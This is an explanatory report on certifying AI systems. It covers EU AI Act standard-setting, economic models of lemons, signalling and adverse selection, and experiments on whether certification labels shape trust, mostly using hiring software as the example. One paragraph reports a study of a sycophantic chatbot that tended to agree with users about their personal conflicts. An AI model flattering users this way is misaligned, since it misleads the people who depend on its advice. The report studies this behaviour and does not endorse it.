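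The Commission's main reply is that it reviews every harmonised standard before citing it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it can stop a text that large companies support. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

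But officials compare a standard with the law. They can reject a draft that contradicts the AI Act or is too vague to test, but the Act sets no minimum selection ratio for them to check against. The Commission also says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

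A second reply is that EU law gives a place in the process to four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. EU grants for all their standards work, not just AI, average €1.65 million a year for the small-business group, €1.37 million for the consumer group, €833,000 for the environmental group and €366,000 for the workers' group. The organisations have no vote, but they do have some power. The small-business group leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer group, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The Commission concedes that all four still find it difficult to contribute to international standards, which are the starting point for many European ones.

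The third reply is that legislators lack the expertise to write test methods and would produce even more complicated laws if they tried. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts this as an advantage of standards, but told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights should not go to private organisations. ANEC similarly argues that standardisation must be a technical tool that follows political decisions. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the consumer organisation BEUC, proposes checking new product laws to ensure that they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. For hiring software, legislators would then choose the fairness measure and the threshold, and engineers would work out how to test for them. However, legislators may be no closer to agreement than the committees are.

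Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman. It asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest and require members' affiliations to be published. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that make AI, and with them much of the necessary expertise. That is a good argument against excluding them, but publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone. On that proposal, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

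The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman credited the Commission with meaningfully reviewing the standards and working to involve civil society, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Paying to read the rules

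Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and generally sell them, so a rejected applicant who wants to check what a certified firm had to do may have to buy the standard.

In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It also held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards the non-profits had requested. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, EN 18286 would have come under the ruling in October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 remains outside it because the Commission has not cited that standard for the AI Act.

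Free access to standards threatens the income that standards bodies earn from selling them. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they embrace "free readability" but want to keep their copyright. In October 2026 the Commission proposed free online repositories for standards developed under EU law, as part of its reform of standard-making. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

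The 2024 ruling concerned finished standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court did not decide whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. An applicant can ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286, but there is no public list of the companies whose employees helped write it.

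## Why would a firm seek a certificate that no law requires?

An employer comparing two hiring tools can check very little of what either vendor says, while the vendors know their own software well. A vendor that has done careful work needs to show this in a way that a careless competitor can't easily copy. Economists have studied this problem since 1970 and have used models to explain why a firm might pay for a certificate and when buyers would be wrong to trust one.

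### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

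In Akerlof's numerical version, no car sells, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times as much. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below *p*, which average *p*/2. Buyers value the average car on offer at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so they don't buy.

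The same can happen with hiring software. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a system they think trustworthy and 40 for any other. Half the vendors are careful, but buyers can't tell which, so they pay the average, 70. If each sale costs a careful vendor 75 and a careless one 10, careful vendors lose 5 per sale and leave the market, and the price falls to 40.

Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written when Akerlof shared the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, gives the general condition. Good sellers leave if

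*v*<sub>H</sub> > λ*w*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*w*<sub>H</sub>

Here *v*<sub>H</sub> is the lowest price a good seller will accept, λ is the share of bad products, and *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>H</sub> are what buyers would pay for bad and good ones. In the software example, 75 is greater than 70.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. An unknown AI company therefore needs a certificate more than a well-known one, which can rely partly on its name.

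### When only careful firms apply

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a seller can prove quality by doing something that takes money or effort. His example was education. Employers can't observe how productive applicants are, but they can see their qualifications. If studying is easier for productive people, they may study just to stand out, even if the course teaches them nothing useful. The signal works only if it takes less money or effort for better sellers to send.

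In the software market, a certificate raises the price from 40 to 100 if buyers believe it, so it is worth 60. Suppose certification costs a careful firm 20, because it already tests its software and keeps records, and a careless firm 80, because it would have to start doing both. The careful firm would gain 40 by applying and the careless firm would lose 20, so only the careful firm applies. Buyers can then safely pay 100 for certified software, and careful vendors can stay in business.

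Now suppose that certification costs the careless firm only 15, perhaps because auditors accept policies copied from a template. Both kinds of firm apply, so buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Once they realise this, they go back to paying 70. The careful firm now spends 75 on its software and 20 on certification, so it loses 25 on each sale, more than it lost before the scheme existed.

A standard can also be too demanding. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else, the requirement separates the groups only if it lies between 1 and 2. Both groups would meet a requirement below 1, and neither would meet one above 2.

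The cost must also depend on the quality that buyers care about. Alder, the invented vendor, keeps excellent records, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cost it little even though its software favours men.

Signalling can even leave careful firms worse off, as Spence noted. If 80% of vendors are careful and there are no certificates, buyers would pay an average of 88, and a careful vendor would earn 13 per sale. Once buyers expect a certificate, a vendor without one gets only 40, so the careful vendor pays for certification and earns 5. Some firms may therefore seek a certificate because their competitors have one, even though they would all prefer that the scheme had never started.

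### When the wrong firms apply

Auditors make mistakes, and firms decide whether to apply. Suppose there are 2,000 vendors, half of them careful. Careful vendors pass the audit 95% of the time and careless ones 60%.

| | Every vendor applies | 30% of careful and 60% of careless vendors apply |
|---|---|---|
| Careful vendors with a certificate | 950 | 285 |
| Careless vendors with a certificate | 600 | 360 |
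| Careful share of certified vendors | 61% | 44% |
| Careful share of uncertified vendors | 11% | 53% |

If everyone applies, a certificate is modest evidence of care, and the lack of one is strong evidence of carelessness. If careless vendors are twice as likely to apply, the audit is just as accurate, but the certified group is worse than the market as a whole, and a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified vendor. This is adverse selection, in which the firms that choose to take part are disproportionately the ones buyers want to avoid.

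With these pass rates, the certificate becomes misleading once careless vendors are more than about 1.6 times as likely to apply as careful ones (0.95 divided by 0.60). That could happen if careful vendors have good reputations and see no need for a certificate, while careless ones need one to reassure customers. Benjamin Edelman found such a pattern among websites that displayed privacy seals.

A buyer therefore needs to know which firms apply for a certificate as well as how strict the audit is. Finding out which firms apply is especially hard for AI certificates, because certification bodies generally keep unsuccessful applications confidential.

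### The case for certifying AI

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) use this economics to argue for AI certification. They explain that buyers have trouble choosing a good supplier and checking afterwards that it keeps its promises. Both problems are severe for AI because users usually lack the data and expertise to judge it.

They also distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect a "credence" attribute only by collecting many observations. One rejected woman can't tell whether Alder's software favours men, but an assessor with thousands of results can. Outsiders can't detect a "Potemkin" attribute however many results they collect. For example, only someone with inside access can check whether a company tested its software before release. Certification can help with both, but a certifier has to test the system for credence attributes and audit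 the firm for Potemkin ones.

Cihon and colleagues expect certificates to encourage better conduct too, since firms can get credit for work that customers would otherwise never see. They warn that this can fail in two ways. A firm may adopt the requirements only on paper, which makes its certificate inaccurate, or it may meet them fully but the requirements don't achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. Alder's certificate is an example of the second failure if buyers take the aim to be fair hiring.

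Their remedies include repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. They also recommend making the process easy for firms that qualify and failure expensive for those that don't. Using the pass rates above, suppose an audit costs any firm 15 and a certificate is still worth 60. A careless firm that passes 60% of the time can expect to gain 0.6 × 60 − 15 = 21, so it applies. If the scheme published failures, and each failure cost the firm 60 in lost business, its expected result would fall by 0.4 × 60 = 24, to −3, and it would not apply. A careful firm would still expect to gain 39.

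Under the ISO rules, a firm that fails can fix its faults and try again without customers hearing about it. This encourages firms to improve, but it also means careless firms risk little by applying.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven early programmes and proposals using public documents and three interviews, then used their own judgement to rate four types of certification. They rated the accuracy of outside certification of AI systems as medium in the text but high in the table. One of the programmes suggests that firms may not seek a certificate even when a government offers one. Malta's government launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in summer 2020, with a dedicated regulator to run it, but no company had applied by May 2021.

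### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small market for lemons to see how people choose AI systems. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

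The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score from a test, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. A final group of 30 people had nine lemons among its ten systems and also saw a data-quality score, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

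The accuracy score helped participants avoid lemons in every market. The table shows what the score revealed and how much more they earned when they could see it. The first three columns follow from the experiment's settings.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
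| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 8, too few to rule out chance |

Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. In the worst market, even a participant who always followed the score would have done better to ignore the AI systems. Like a certificate, a high score was useful only when most of the systems that had one were good.

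Participants who saw the accuracy score didn't delegate more often than those who saw only names, but they earned more because they chose better systems. Full information helped most, raising earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no information in the same market. Participants with full information still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

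The experiment supports giving buyers a simple, relevant measurement even when it is incomplete. It is less relevant to voluntary certification because every system had a score, so a low score always exposed a lemon. A missing certificate is harder to interpret, because a good firm may not have applied. The scores were also truthful and free, sellers couldn't change their prices or leave the market, and nobody measured fairness. Erlei and colleagues favour enforceable minimum disclosure in a standard format, partly because sellers who choose what to disclose tend to publish only favourable results.

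Firms have a reason to prefer a certificate to full disclosure. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives competitors and potential opponents in court a list of them. A certificate lets the company show buyers that someone has examined the system, while keeping the details private. But it gives a rejected applicant less to use than a published test result would.

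### Who asks for certificates?

The clearest demand comes from large customers that write certification into their purchasing rules. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance, either by having an assessor check it against the AI section of Microsoft's own requirements or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before a contract can go ahead. An earlier version of the programme required the certificate itself for sensitive uses of AI, according to Chris Lippert, a director at Schellman, which sells such audits.

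No law forces these suppliers to obtain a certificate, but they may lose a major customer if they have neither form of assurance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, an American auditing standard for data security, spread in the same way. Business customers started asking for it when choosing suppliers, and it became almost compulsory without legislation.

Certificates can also save work, because large buyers often send each supplier a long questionnaire whose answers may overlap with what an auditor has already checked. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had paired its ISO/IEC 42001 certification for Microsoft 365 with information in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, where many buyers can consult it.

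Purchasing rules that require a certificate can make certification profitable even for careless firms. In the signalling example, a careless firm could sell uncertified software for 40, so it wouldn't spend 80 on a certificate that raised its price by 60. If buyers refuse uncertified software, the certificate is worth the full 100, and the careless firm can spend 10 on its software and 80 on certification and still make a profit of 10. The more business depends on a certificate, the stricter the audit must be to keep careless firms out.

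**Insurers.** An insurer also knows less about a firm's AI than the firm does. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% were interested in cover for the risks of generative AI, and two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest was higher among firms that used the technology heavily or had already had serious incidents, which the association sees as a hint of adverse selection.

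An insurer could use certificates to tell these customers apart, and AIUC-1 links certification directly to insurance. But the survey measured firms' demand for insurance, not insurers' demand for certificates. Insurers can also sort customers using a method described by the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. They can offer a cheap policy under which the customer pays part of any loss and an expensive one with full cover. A firm that expects few incidents will tend to choose the cheap policy, which reveals something about its risk without an audit.

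A reliable certificate should interest investors if they value careful AI work but can't recognise it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital professionals, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firms had enough expertise in responsible AI, and 14% rated their firm's ability to assess AI risks as good.

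Reframe Venture, a responsible-investment group, ran the survey with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute from September 2025 to February 2026 (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). It recruited through an open call in its newsletter and hoped for 100 responses. Investors who already care about responsible AI were probably more likely to read the call and answer it, so the 73% can't be generalized to venture capital as a whole. The 73% amounts to about 41 people, and the 14% to about eight.

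The organisers also have a stake in the subject, since Reframe Venture provides training and a tool for assessing AI companies. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the survey's research lead, Oliver Nixon, acknowledges that investors are struggling to act on their beliefs. UK Private Capital (2026), a trade body, reported in June that talk of responsible investing "took a back seat" at an industry event, although it saw a growing need for AI governance. The evidence of investor demand is therefore much weaker than the evidence of buyer demand, which includes at least one large company that has made assurance a condition of doing business.

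### A proposal to certify outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the existing schemes measure the wrong thing. Their paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and is open advocacy for certification. They compare ten frameworks, laws, labels and tools, and find that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. They also rate ISO/IEC 42001 as providing no market signal, which seems too harsh given that Microsoft accepts the certificate from its AI suppliers.

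Under the proposal, independent assessors would examine AI systems in use, including the people and procedures around them, and keep doing so after release. They would look for benefits as well as harms and report results in a form that lets buyers compare systems. Certificates would come in tiers, as in the LEED green-building scheme. The lowest tier would rely largely on evidence that responsible firms already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger proof of good outcomes.

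Awarding certificates in tiers, based on results that an outsider has verified, could make them better signals of how careful a firm is. A careless firm can easily copy a policy document, but would find it much harder to produce a year of good results. Tiers would also let buyers distinguish between firms that would all receive the same certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.

Measuring outcomes is difficult, however, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that shared measures of benefit are still immature. For Alder's software, an assessor could count how many women reached an interview. Checking whether the software chose the best candidates would be harder, because employers have no record of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a benefit. An employer might want to fill jobs faster, while applicants might care more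 about a fair hearing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would give affected communities a part in that decision, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also accept that buyers may keep choosing by price, convenience, speed or brand. They therefore want certificates to count in purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Microsoft's rule shows that a buyer can make certificates count, but a stricter scheme may still struggle to compete, because a supplier that can satisfy Microsoft with a management certificate has little reason to pay for an outcome-based one unless other customers ask for it.

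## Do certificates change how far people trust an AI system?

In most experiments, people say they trust an AI system more after reading that it has a certification label. Economists' signalling models depend on a reaction like this, because a careful firm gains nothing from a certificate that buyers ignore. Researchers know much less about whether labels help people tell good systems from bad ones.

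Most of this research concerns labels aimed at the public, and participants are usually told that a particular product has earned one. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages AI, forbid that kind of product label. The results therefore apply more directly to product labels than to management certificates. They also apply more to consumers and job applicants than to corporate buyers, who may have time to read an audit report.

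### Before and after a label

Scharowski and colleagues ran an early test with an adapted version of the Digital Trust Label. They surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, who matched the population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes AI system (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes one (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each system and how willing they were to use it. They then read about the label, judged how important its criteria were, and rated the same systems again as if each had received the label.

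| Average rating | Before the label | With the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four increases are too large to attribute to chance. Willingness to use the system rose especially sharply among the 66 people who chose hiring, from 36 to 64. These figures are probably medians, which would explain why the rise is so much larger than the averages in the table. When asked directly, 81% of all participants said they would prefer an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI.

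The design may overstate the effect. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. After several questions about the label, many people could also have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants. The researchers say they designed and analysed the study independently.

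Before the survey, the team interviewed 12 people, and their answers show that a label is easy to misread. Eleven implied that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two implied this about the criteria for "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, preregistered online experiment in which trust seals for AI systems generally did not affect participants' trust. Trust did increase, however, among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. One explanation is that a seal passes on its issuer's reputation. Another is that some people are more trusting of both institutions and AI, in which case a more reputable issuer might not help.

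### Three experiments with invented systems

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, showed a label to some participants and not to others, to avoid the problems of asking the same people twice. In the main scenario, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", an invented AI system, to decide whom to interview. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with various statements. Some, such as "MyJob is competent", measured trust in the system's competence. Others measured trust in its goodwill and integrity, and a third group measured whether people intended to use such systems.

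The first experiment compared a simple label with no label. The second added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The researchers recruited volunteers for both experiments through social media and direct messages. Their average age was 28 and most lived in Germany, so they do not represent the general public.

For the third experiment, the researchers used Prolific, a paid online panel, to recruit a sample that approximated the British population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant rated two systems. In the high-stakes version, one system assessed job applications and the other university applications. In the low-stakes version, one recommended music and the other television series. Half the participants saw the detailed label on one of their systems, and the rest saw no label.

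| Experiment | Comparison | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Simple label and no label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | Simple label and no label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | Detailed label and no label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | Detailed label and a statement that the system has no label | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

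The label raised trust in all three experiments, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Experiments 1 and 2 used the same simple label and hiring scenario with similar volunteers, yet the effect on trust in competence was more than twice as large in experiment 2. The margins of error do not overlap, and nothing in the design obviously explains the difference.

Experiment 3 had by far the best sample and the smallest effect on intention to use, about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). This may still overstate the effect in everyday conditions. People in the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which could have lowered their ratings. In a shop or on a job site, people would not normally be told this.

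The detailed label, which listed the requirements, raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, and trust in goodwill and integrity by 0.41 points more. The paper does not directly compare the two labels on intention to use, where their results were closer. Accountability is one of the expert group's seven requirements, so a label can raise trust by listing it even if it gives an applicant nobody to question.

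People also inferred things that an audit could hardly establish. Ratings of statements about goodwill, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", rose in every experiment. Participants knew only that an invented system had a label, so they seem to have taken it as a sign of good character as well as competence. The paper's own comparisons do not support its conclusion that labels work mainly through trust in competence. None of the three experiments found that trust in competence accounted for significantly more of the effect on intention to use than trust in goodwill and integrity did.

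In experiment 3, participants saw the high-stakes systems as more consequential, but the label's effect was much the same as for the low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues had reported a stronger effect when stakes were high, though on trust the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scharowski's Swiss participants trusted high-stakes systems less to begin with, so their trust had more room to rise. The researchers also tested whether trust rose for each type of system, but not whether it rose more for one than the other. Relative to how much individual changes varied, trust rose by about half a standard deviation for both. Only willingness to use the systems rose noticeably more when stakes were high.

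All three experiments measured what people said about an imaginary situation, and the researchers did not check whether participants noticed or understood the label. Intention to use is also an odd measure for hiring software, because the employer chooses it, not the applicant. A label might make applicants feel better about a process they cannot avoid, or more willing to apply, but neither is the same as a customer choosing a product.

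### Systems without a label

A label on one system can reduce trust in another that has none. In experiment 3, people rated their trust in the unlabeled system's competence at 3.92 on average if they saw a label on the other system, and at 4.21 if they saw no labels. Those who saw a label also rated their intention to use the unlabeled system about 0.3 points lower. Their trust in its goodwill and integrity was slightly lower too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

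The loss is much smaller than the gain for the labelled system, and it too may depend on participants being told that the system had no label. The loss could disappear if buyers don't notice that a label is missing, or grow if certification became so common that people expected it.

Whether this loss of trust is justified depends on why the label is missing. Scharowski and colleagues point out that when labels are voluntary, a system without one may have failed its assessment or never been assessed. De Almeida and colleagues note that the loss of trust in unlabelled systems is a bigger problem if certification is slow or biased. Birch, the invented vendor with the fairer software, would lose some trust while it completed its missing impact assessments, and Alder would gain some as soon as it could show a label.

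### Who issues the label, and what it covers

Who issued the label may help explain why one study found no general effect and others found large ones. In the later experiments with MyJob, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from the European Commission's expert group. This description addresses doubts people might have about who issued the label and how the system was checked. A seal from an organisation that people don't know or trust gives them less reason to trust the system. The studies also differ in other ways, so they cannot prove that the issuer caused the different results.

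In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) asked 203 people in Germany to judge invented certificates whose features varied. The certifying organisation most influenced how trustworthy people considered the AI. The criteria and the frequency of checks mattered moderately, and self-certification hardly mattered.

People tend to prefer certificates from public or non-profit bodies. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) reports an online experiment covering four areas in which AI makes decisions. Consumers approved most of certification by the government, followed by non-profit and then commercial certifiers. When Scharowski and colleagues asked in an open question who should award a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

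These preferences do not match how most AI certification works. The Swiss interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the firms they audit, but Schellman and Mastermind, which certify several of the largest AI companies, are businesses paid by the firms they audit. A label that named an auditor paid this way might raise trust less than the expert foundation did in the MyJob experiments. But people who see only the label may never learn who paid for the audit.

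Sarah Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues compared the views of 15 experts and 15 lay users in a 2026 paper, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, both groups wanted compulsory certification for high-risk AI, designed for its particular use, with tests in real conditions, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. For medical AI, experts also wanted assessors to examine how well the doctor and the system perform together. With only 30 participants, the study is better at identifying concerns than at measuring how common they are.

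An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of how labels might communicate an AI model's properties, wanted some central control so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". The Swiss interviewees feared that too many labels would confuse people, as had already happened with organic food.

Trust also depends on what the certificate covers. For high-risk uses, participants in the study by Kahdan and colleagues trusted certification of the AI application itself more than certification of the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, management-system certificates appeared to earn the most trust. Hiring is a high-risk use under EU law, so applicants would probably find a test of the ranking software more convincing than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if they understood the difference.

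People may not understand what a certification seal means. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted a seal to show that the AI system had been verified, but that they understood verification seals least. People could therefore trust a management certificate as if it were a product test.

A label can also fail to reassure people because they don't trust it. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* describes an experiment in which 180 people considered an organisation that used either AI or a person for selection interviews. Participants were less attracted to the organisation that used AI, partly because they thought its procedure was less fair. Their trust in the certification label was crucial to how fair they found the procedure.

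### After people have used the system

Most of these participants never saw the AI system do anything. Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues instead had 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, varying whether the system was certified and how reliable it was. The main figures from their 2026 paper, *Certified But Imperfect*, are in a summary of the same name by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

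Before using the system, participants trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones, with average scores of 3.53 and 3.19. Their vigilance, meaning how alert they were to possible mistakes, was about 5% lower for certified systems (3.67 compared with 3.87). Though small, this drop is a direct sign of the problem that the Swiss interviewees called blind trust.

After participants used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability became the strongest predictor of both. A first impression based on a certificate can therefore fade quickly when people have better evidence.

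The certificate still affected trust indirectly when the system performed badly. People had expected more from a certified system, so its mistakes disappointed them more, which reduced their trust. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where part of the team works, says certification raised users' expectations beyond what it could guarantee. A vendor with an unreliable product might therefore gain customers through a certificate and then lose their trust faster.

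This correction depends on users noticing the mistakes. A recruiter who uses Alder's software meets the applicants it advances but seldom learns how well the rejected women would have done the job. The recruiter might use the software for months without discovering the ratio of 0.7, so the trust created by a certificate could last much longer than it did in the experiment. Lower vigilance would then do more harm, because the recruiter would find the bias only by looking for it.

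People's stated trust in an AI system can also change without much change in its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with warnings, the opposite of certificates. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Warnings about this tendency or its effects lowered stated trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how susceptible people were to the chatbot's advice. Labelling the chatbot as AI did not significantly change people's perceptions of it. Certificates may work differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a higher trust rating as proof that people's behaviour will change.

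### Do labels direct trust towards better systems?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how good a system is. Researchers can test this by checking whether people trust better systems more than worse ones, or whether people follow a single system's correct advice and reject its mistakes.

The Swiss survey and the MyJob experiments could not test whether people trusted the systems too much or too little, because participants had no information about how well the systems performed, and MyJob did not exist. When such a paper reports that a label successfully communicates trustworthiness, it has shown only that the label raises trust.

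*Certified But Imperfect* included both reliable and unreliable systems, and participants learned to trust the reliable ones more by using them. The researchers gave certificates to both kinds, so the certificates could not help participants tell which systems were better.

One result of the experiment looks more like calibration. Participants using an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. OwnYourAI presents this as a sign that certificates support appropriate reliance, but the same result could occur if certification made people follow more of the system's advice, right or wrong. Showing calibration would also require evidence that participants rejected wrong advice at least as often when the system was certified, and the summary includes none.

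The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closest to showing calibrated trust, because accuracy scores on every system helped participants choose better ones. It supports a recommendation by Scharowski and colleagues that labels include performance figures or appear alongside them. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* doubted that such figures would help with trust. They may well not raise it, but they are useful because they could lower trust in a poor system.

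A rough calculation shows how a label without such figures might affect calibration. Suppose, as in experiment 3, that a label adds 0.8 points to trust in a system's competence and that lacking one when others have it subtracts 0.3. Suppose also that careful vendors pass the audit 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, the pass rates used earlier to show how the wrong firms might apply. If every vendor applies, average trust in careful vendors' systems rises by 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.75 points.

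| Average change in trust, compared with a market without labels | Every vendor applies | 30% of careful and 60% of careless vendors apply |
|---|---|---|
| Careful vendors' systems | +0.75 | +0.01 |
| Careless vendors' systems | +0.36 | +0.10 |

If every vendor applies for the label, it widens the gap in trust between careful and careless vendors' systems, which is an improvement. But people also trust the careless vendors' systems more than before. If careless vendors are twice as likely to apply, their systems gain more trust than the careful vendors' do.

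Average trust in careless vendors' systems would fall only if fewer than about 27% of them held the label (0.3 divided by 1.1). The limit would be lower if people gave missing labels less attention than they did in the experiment. If people ignored missing labels entirely, every label awarded to a careless vendor would raise average trust in careless vendors' systems, however many others the auditors had turned away.

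## Does certification change what firms do?

If a certified firm is more careful than others, certification may have made it so, or it may have applied because it was careful already. A buyer choosing between two vendors can reasonably trust the firm more in either case. But a government that wants to encourage certification needs to know which explanation is right, because more certificates will lead to better conduct only if certification itself changes firms.

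### What a good study needs

To find out whether certification changes what firms do, researchers need to compare certified firms with similar uncertified ones, using a measure of conduct that the firms do not control. They also need a way to tell whether certified firms improved or were already better when they applied.

Suppose researchers followed vendors of hiring software and recorded how often the software advanced women relative to men, where 1 means equally often.

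| Average ratio | Before certification | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors that obtained a certificate | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Similar vendors that did not | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |

Certification can account for only 0.02 of the 0.08 rise that a certified vendor could truthfully advertise. Uncertified vendors improved by 0.06 over the same period, perhaps because better training data became available to everyone. Economists call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give a gap of 0.04, half of which already existed at the start.

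The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace if nobody had obtained a certificate, but firms that seek certificates may already be improving faster. UKAS's *The economic value of accredited management systems certification report* (2026) found that construction firms with ISO 9001 certificates had higher labour productivity than firms without them. The two groups' trends had differed before certification, however, so the report advises caution. It suggests that certification consolidates the performance of firms that were already well organised. This concession is more credible because UKAS accredits certification bodies and has no obvious reason to play down the effect of certificates. The report measured revenue and productivity, which are weak evidence of how firms treat outsiders.

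Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record, but they can't match firms on traits they can't observe, such as how much the managers care. Random assignment, which researchers used to study pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, would solve this, but researchers can't require a random half of firms to seek a voluntary certificate.

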